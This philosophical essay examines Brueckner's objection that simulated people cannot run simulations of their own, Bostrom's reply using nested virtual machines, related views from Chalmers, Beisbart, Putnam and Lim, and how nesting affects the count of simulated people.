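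Bostrom imagines a base-level world with 100 simulated worlds, each of which contains 100 more. The simulations stop there, so 10,000 of the 10,101 worlds contain none. If every world has the same number of people, the odds that you are a Sim are 10,100 to 1 before you know whether your world runs simulations. If you then find that it does, it must be one of 101 worlds, of which 100 are simulated, and the odds fall to 100 to 1. You are still very probably a Sim, but the discovery is evidence against it. If there were only one level of simulations, the same discovery would prove that you were not a Sim.

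The calculation takes the number of simulations as known. If we ran them, however, we would also learn that they are feasible and that somebody wants them, and Bostrom has this evidence in mind. Thomas accepts that such a discovery could raise the expected ratio, but he thinks its overall effect is hard to judge.

Exact copies are a special case. According to Chalmers, Bostrom thinks that if you create a trillion perfect simulations of yourself, each with the experience of creating a trillion more, you should become much more confident that you are one of the copies. If the simulations lack that experience, you can be sure you are not one of them.

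For other simulations, much depends on how often Sims run simulations of their own. If simulators limit the computing power that simulated civilizations can use, as Bostrom suggests in the 2025 FAQ, most civilizations might be simulated and never run simulations themselves. The more likely this is, the more strongly running our own ancestor-simulations would suggest that we are at the base level.

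## Whether simulated people could create simulated people

Brueckner denies that Sims could run simulations of their own. In the passages that Bostrom quotes, the argument goes like this:

1. A Sim cannot really build a computer. He "merely seems to build one within his simulation".
2. To create another human-like Sim, he would have to really build a real computer for that mind to run on.
3. So a Sim cannot really create another Sim.

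Brueckner supports the first premise with the brain in a vat, a thought experiment in which a brain floating in a tank receives false experiences. The brain may experience building a second brain in a second vat, but no second brain comes into existence. Brueckner concludes that the idea of stacked virtual machines producing ever more conscious Sims "seems to be just a confusion".

Brueckner also quotes Bostrom as writing that Sims "will run their own ancestor-simulations". Bostrom complains that he actually wrote "may then run", and that he was only raising a possibility, which he went on to question. The rest of the quotation is accurate. The changed verb doesn't affect the three steps, because if Sims can't create Sims at all, "may" is as wrong as "will". It does matter to Brueckner's suggestion that Bostrom gets his large number of Sims partly from nested simulations run by Sims.

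### Programs inside programs

Bostrom agrees that nobody creates a Sim by dreaming of programming one. But when a computer program emulates another program, the computer really performs the emulated program's computation. He returns to his 2003 example of a Java applet, a small web program, running on a virtual machine. He says he could write an applet that acts as a virtual machine and runs a second applet.

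If the innermost applet adds 17 and 25, the virtual machine running it carries out the addition by issuing instructions of its own. Each machine further out does the same, until the instructions reach the physical processor and its circuits switch. If the applet had multiplied instead, the circuits would have switched in a different pattern. The extra layers slow the calculation, but the hardware still computes the 42 that appears on the screen.

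Bostrom argues that a Sim's actions affect what the base-level computer does. If she lifts her left arm, that computer performs a different computation than if she lifts her right. If she writes a program and runs it on a simulated computer, the base-level machine carries out steps it otherwise would not have. If her program is an ancestor-simulation, its inhabitants exist in the base-level hardware just as she does. Brueckner does not challenge substrate-independence, the assumption that a suitable program would be conscious on any hardware, so he has no grounds for saying that she is conscious but they are not.

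This also exposes a gap in the second premise. A new mind needs a real computer to run on, but its creator doesn't need to have built that computer. Someone can create a running program on a rented server without building any hardware. The Sim is in much the same position, except that she doesn't know about the server.

### Dreams, vats and faked machines

Bostrom's reply treats the brain in a vat as a brain that hallucinates, but in the usual version it is wired to a computer. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, describes a simulation that sends the brain the signals a body would send and uses the brain's outgoing signals to move a simulated body. If this brain builds a computer in its simulated world and runs a program on it, the outside machine actually performs the program's steps, such as additions, provided that it simulates the computer in enough detail. The brain can't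 build a second brain in a vat this way, because a simulated brain isn't made of tissue. Brueckner's comparison is therefore right about brains and vats but wrong about computers.

A person can really do a sum in a dream, such as working out that 7 times 8 is 56. But dreaming of a finished ancestor-simulation creates no people, because the sleeping brain produces the impression of a result without carrying out any of the steps. Chalmers goes further and says that if someone has always been dreaming, and part of their mind really models a whole world, then the objects in the dream exist and consist of the dreamer's own mental processes.

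Bostrom's position is harder to defend if the simulators show a Sim a machine that appears to run an ancestor-simulation but make up what it displays. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom expects simulators to alter instrument readings and data files if an experiment would otherwise reveal the simulation. If they faked a nested simulation in the same way, the Sim would only seem to have created people, as Brueckner says.

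It is hard to say how much this would save them. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) discusses the similar question of whether simulators could run New York in detail and fake the rest of the world. Suppose a New Yorker remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. A crude model of Schwitzgebel would be easy to detect, so Chalmers thinks the simulators would need something close to a full simulation of him, and of most other people New Yorkers have talked to at length. They might use advanced language models instead, but he says it is far from clear that anything could behave convincingly like a human without being conscious.

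By this reasoning, a Sim who interviewed the inhabitants of her ancestor-simulation at length might force the simulators to actually create some of them. But she could interview only a few out of billions, and the simulators could leave out the rest or edit her memories. Faking the nested simulation could take very little computing power, and it would then contain few conscious people or none.

Bostrom's argument therefore shows that Sims could create Sims if the base-level computer actually runs their programs, but not that the computer would run them. This is enough to answer Brueckner, who says that Sims could not create Sims at all, and Bostrom claims only that a Sim "might well succeed".

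### Hardware that resembles a brain

Computationalism is the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. At the end of his reply, Bostrom says a form of computationalism would be odd if it accepted that emulations of brains could be conscious but denied that emulations of those emulations could be. Someone could reach almost the same position in a less odd way, but they would need a different view of what a computer has in common with a brain.

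Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, grants that consciousness depends on a system's structure, not its material, but denies that an ordinary general-purpose computer acquires the right structure by simulating a brain. The computer's successive states correspond to those of the brain, which is why scientists can use it to make predictions, but its parts do not interact as the brain's parts do. The number that describes a particular neuron may move from one place in memory to another. The stored program affects what happens at every step, and nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

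Beisbart adds that, at the hardware level, a machine simulating a brain does the same kind of thing as a machine simulating a galaxy, so if the first were conscious, the second should be too. One could avoid this conclusion by picking out exactly those hardware states that correspond to conscious brain states. Beisbart finds it implausible that such an artificial grouping could determine what is conscious, because the states have nothing else in common.

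Beisbart leaves aside special hardware whose electronic parts are connected like neurons, because it might resemble a brain closely enough to be conscious. Suppose the simulators use such hardware for the brains of first-level Sims. Beisbart still expects the Sims' surroundings to run on all-purpose machines, and those surroundings include any computer a Sim builds. Even if she designed neuron-like chips, an all-purpose machine would be simulating them. First-level Sims would then be conscious and nested ones would not, as Brueckner wanted.

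Brueckner could use this argument only by adding a premise about consciousness, and that premise would rule out conscious Sims on ordinary computers at every level, including the first.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raises a related objection. He suspects that experience depends on electrical oscillations in living neurons, which a simulation would represent but not have. Chalmers replies that the parts of a computer actually affect one another, in patterns that replicate those among neurons at some level of abstraction, and that he and Godfrey-Smith disagree about which level matters for consciousness. Chalmers thinks an abstract pattern is enough, but regards biological views as serious possibilities. If an abstract pattern is enough, an emulation of an emulation should be as capable of consciousness as a direct one, because both preserve the pattern.

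### What "really" adds

Brueckner's argument relies heavily on the word "really". One way to test the argument is to ask what a Sim means when she says she has built a computer.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a word or image can refer to a thing only if it has a suitable causal connection with that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* gives his example of a Martian who sees a blob of paint that happens to look like a tree. Mars has no trees, and the Martian has never had even indirect contact with one, so the resulting mental image does not represent a tree.

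Putnam applied this to brains that have always been in vats. These brains' word "tree" has no connection with trees, so it must refer to something else or to nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, Donald Davidson thought their sentences about trees were about the computer's electronic impulses. A vat brain that says "There is a tree in front of me" would then be right whenever the computer is sending the appropriate impulses.

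Brueckner had published a reconstruction of Putnam's argument in 1986. He concluded that the argument shows at most that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false whoever says it. Since the sentence would mean something different inside a vat, you might know that it was false without knowing which claim you were making.

On a causal account like Putnam's, a Sim's word "computer" refers to the things in her world that led her to use it, which are patterns in the base-level machine. She has made one of those patterns, so her claim to have built a computer is true. Brueckner could answer that she has built a computer only in her sense of the word.

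Chalmers gives a reason to doubt that the two senses differ. He thinks some words change their reference inside a simulation, so that a Sim's "hair" refers to virtual hair and her "Tucson" to a virtual city. But he lists "computer" and "action" among the words that keep their meaning, because they depend on general ideas about causes and minds rather than on samples of the stuff around the speaker. If a computer is anything with the right causal organisation, a Sim can build one in our sense, out of unusual material.

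Chalmers also defends the broader view that simulated objects are real and consist of bits. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), he answers Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who both reject this view with arguments about space. Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that people in a simulation are wrong to attribute them to the things around them. Peacocke imagines a flat world of sounds that interact only when they are close in pitch. Pitch there behaves like a third dimension, but he says it isn't one, and he concludes that something can play part of the role of space without being spatial.

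If Horgan and Peacocke are right, a Sim's desk may not be a real desk. Their objections don't obviously affect the Sim's programs, because adding numbers doesn't require anything of a particular size or shape. Bostrom can therefore defend nested Sims without settling whether simulated desks are real. In the 2025 FAQ, he says that calling a simulated world not "really real" adds no clarity.

Lim makes a similar objection about descendants in *Why we are not living in the computer simulation*. Lim says that simulated conscious beings cannot have descendants, so nobody can coherently believe that they live in a simulation run by their own race's descendants. Lim calls this straightforward and gives no further argument for the premise, while granting that our descendants might simulate conscious beings. But if such a simulation includes births, and each child's features depend on those of its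 simulated parents, it is hard to see what the child lacks as a descendant except biological tissue.

Bostrom's argument does not require a Sim's simulators to be her own descendants. The people who run an ancestor-simulation descend from the original population, which the Sims resemble. So Lim could be right that no Sim lives in a simulation run by her own descendants and still be a Sim herself.

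### Whether nesting adds to the total

Bostrom also doubts that he would have used nested simulations to argue that Sims are numerous, even if he had believed they were. All the computing power comes from the base level. If the simulations run there need more computing power because their inhabitants run simulations too, the simulators may run fewer of them.

Suppose the simulators have 1,000 units of computing power and a simulation without nested ones uses 1 unit. The table shows what happens if each first-level simulation contains nine nested ones.

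| Arrangement | First-level | Nested | Total | Units used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No nesting | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nested ones cost 1 unit each | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nested ones cost 2 units each | 52 | 468 | 520 | 988 |
| Nested ones cost 1 unit each, first-level number fixed at 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The total rises only in the last case, which needs ten times as much computing power. The simulators might have that much if they stopped at 1,000 because they wanted no more. This is quite possible on Bostrom's 2003 estimates, since a planet-sized computer could run at least a million ancestor-simulations per second. But if every simulated civilization ran nine more, there would be about 10^22 simulations twenty levels further down. Each would take 10^36 operations, so the same computer would need almost 400 million years for that level alone.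 Nesting can therefore raise the total, but only up to a limit set by the base level's finite resources.

Harris's argument that mature civilizations would avoid such simulations starts from the same branching. If Sims are as able and willing to run simulations as their makers, each level should contain far more people than the one before, and a Sim has no reason to think she is near the base.

Bostrom suggested in 2025 that simulators could limit a simulated civilization's computing power or end the civilization soon after it begins to use too much, without necessarily ending the people in it. He therefore thinks that most civilizations may be "leaf nodes", the ends of the branches in a tree of simulations, unless the base level allows infinite computation. This leaves less practical difference between him and Brueckner than the 2009 reply suggests, since Bostrom now thinks that most simulated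 civilizations may never create simulated people, which Brueckner says none of them can do.

Harris mentions Brueckner's objection in a footnote and says that, for the paper's purposes, it doesn't matter whether Sims create simulations or "merely simulate the creation of simulations". This is reasonable as long as the Sims' attempt uses a lot of computing power, because a nested simulation with nobody conscious in it could still overload the underlying computers. But if the simulators faked its output using little computing power, the danger Harris relies on would be much smaller.

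The simulation argument does not need nested simulations. Chalmers reconstructs its head count in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. His formula for f_sim, the fraction of people who are Sims, counts the people in unsimulated civilizations and in the ancestor-simulations those civilizations run. With 1,000 first-level Sims for every unsimulated person, f_sim is about 0.999. Adding nine nested simulations to each first-level one would raise it to about 0.9999, but if Brueckner is right, it stays at about 0.999.

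The fraction of people who are simulated, f_sim, could fall slightly if Sims wasted computing power on attempts that produced nobody. If they wasted nine-tenths of it, there would be only 100 Sims for every unsimulated person, and f_sim would be about 0.99. Bostrom's estimates leave a margin of many orders of magnitude, so this loss would not undermine his conclusion that at least one of the three alternatives is true.

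Brueckner's conclusion would matter more to Bostrom's picture of a reality with many levels. If no Sim can create another, anyone who creates a conscious Sim lives at the base level, including our simulators, if we have any. We could not use this to find out which level we are on, because a Sim who tried and failed to create one might see the same thing on her screen as someone who succeeded.
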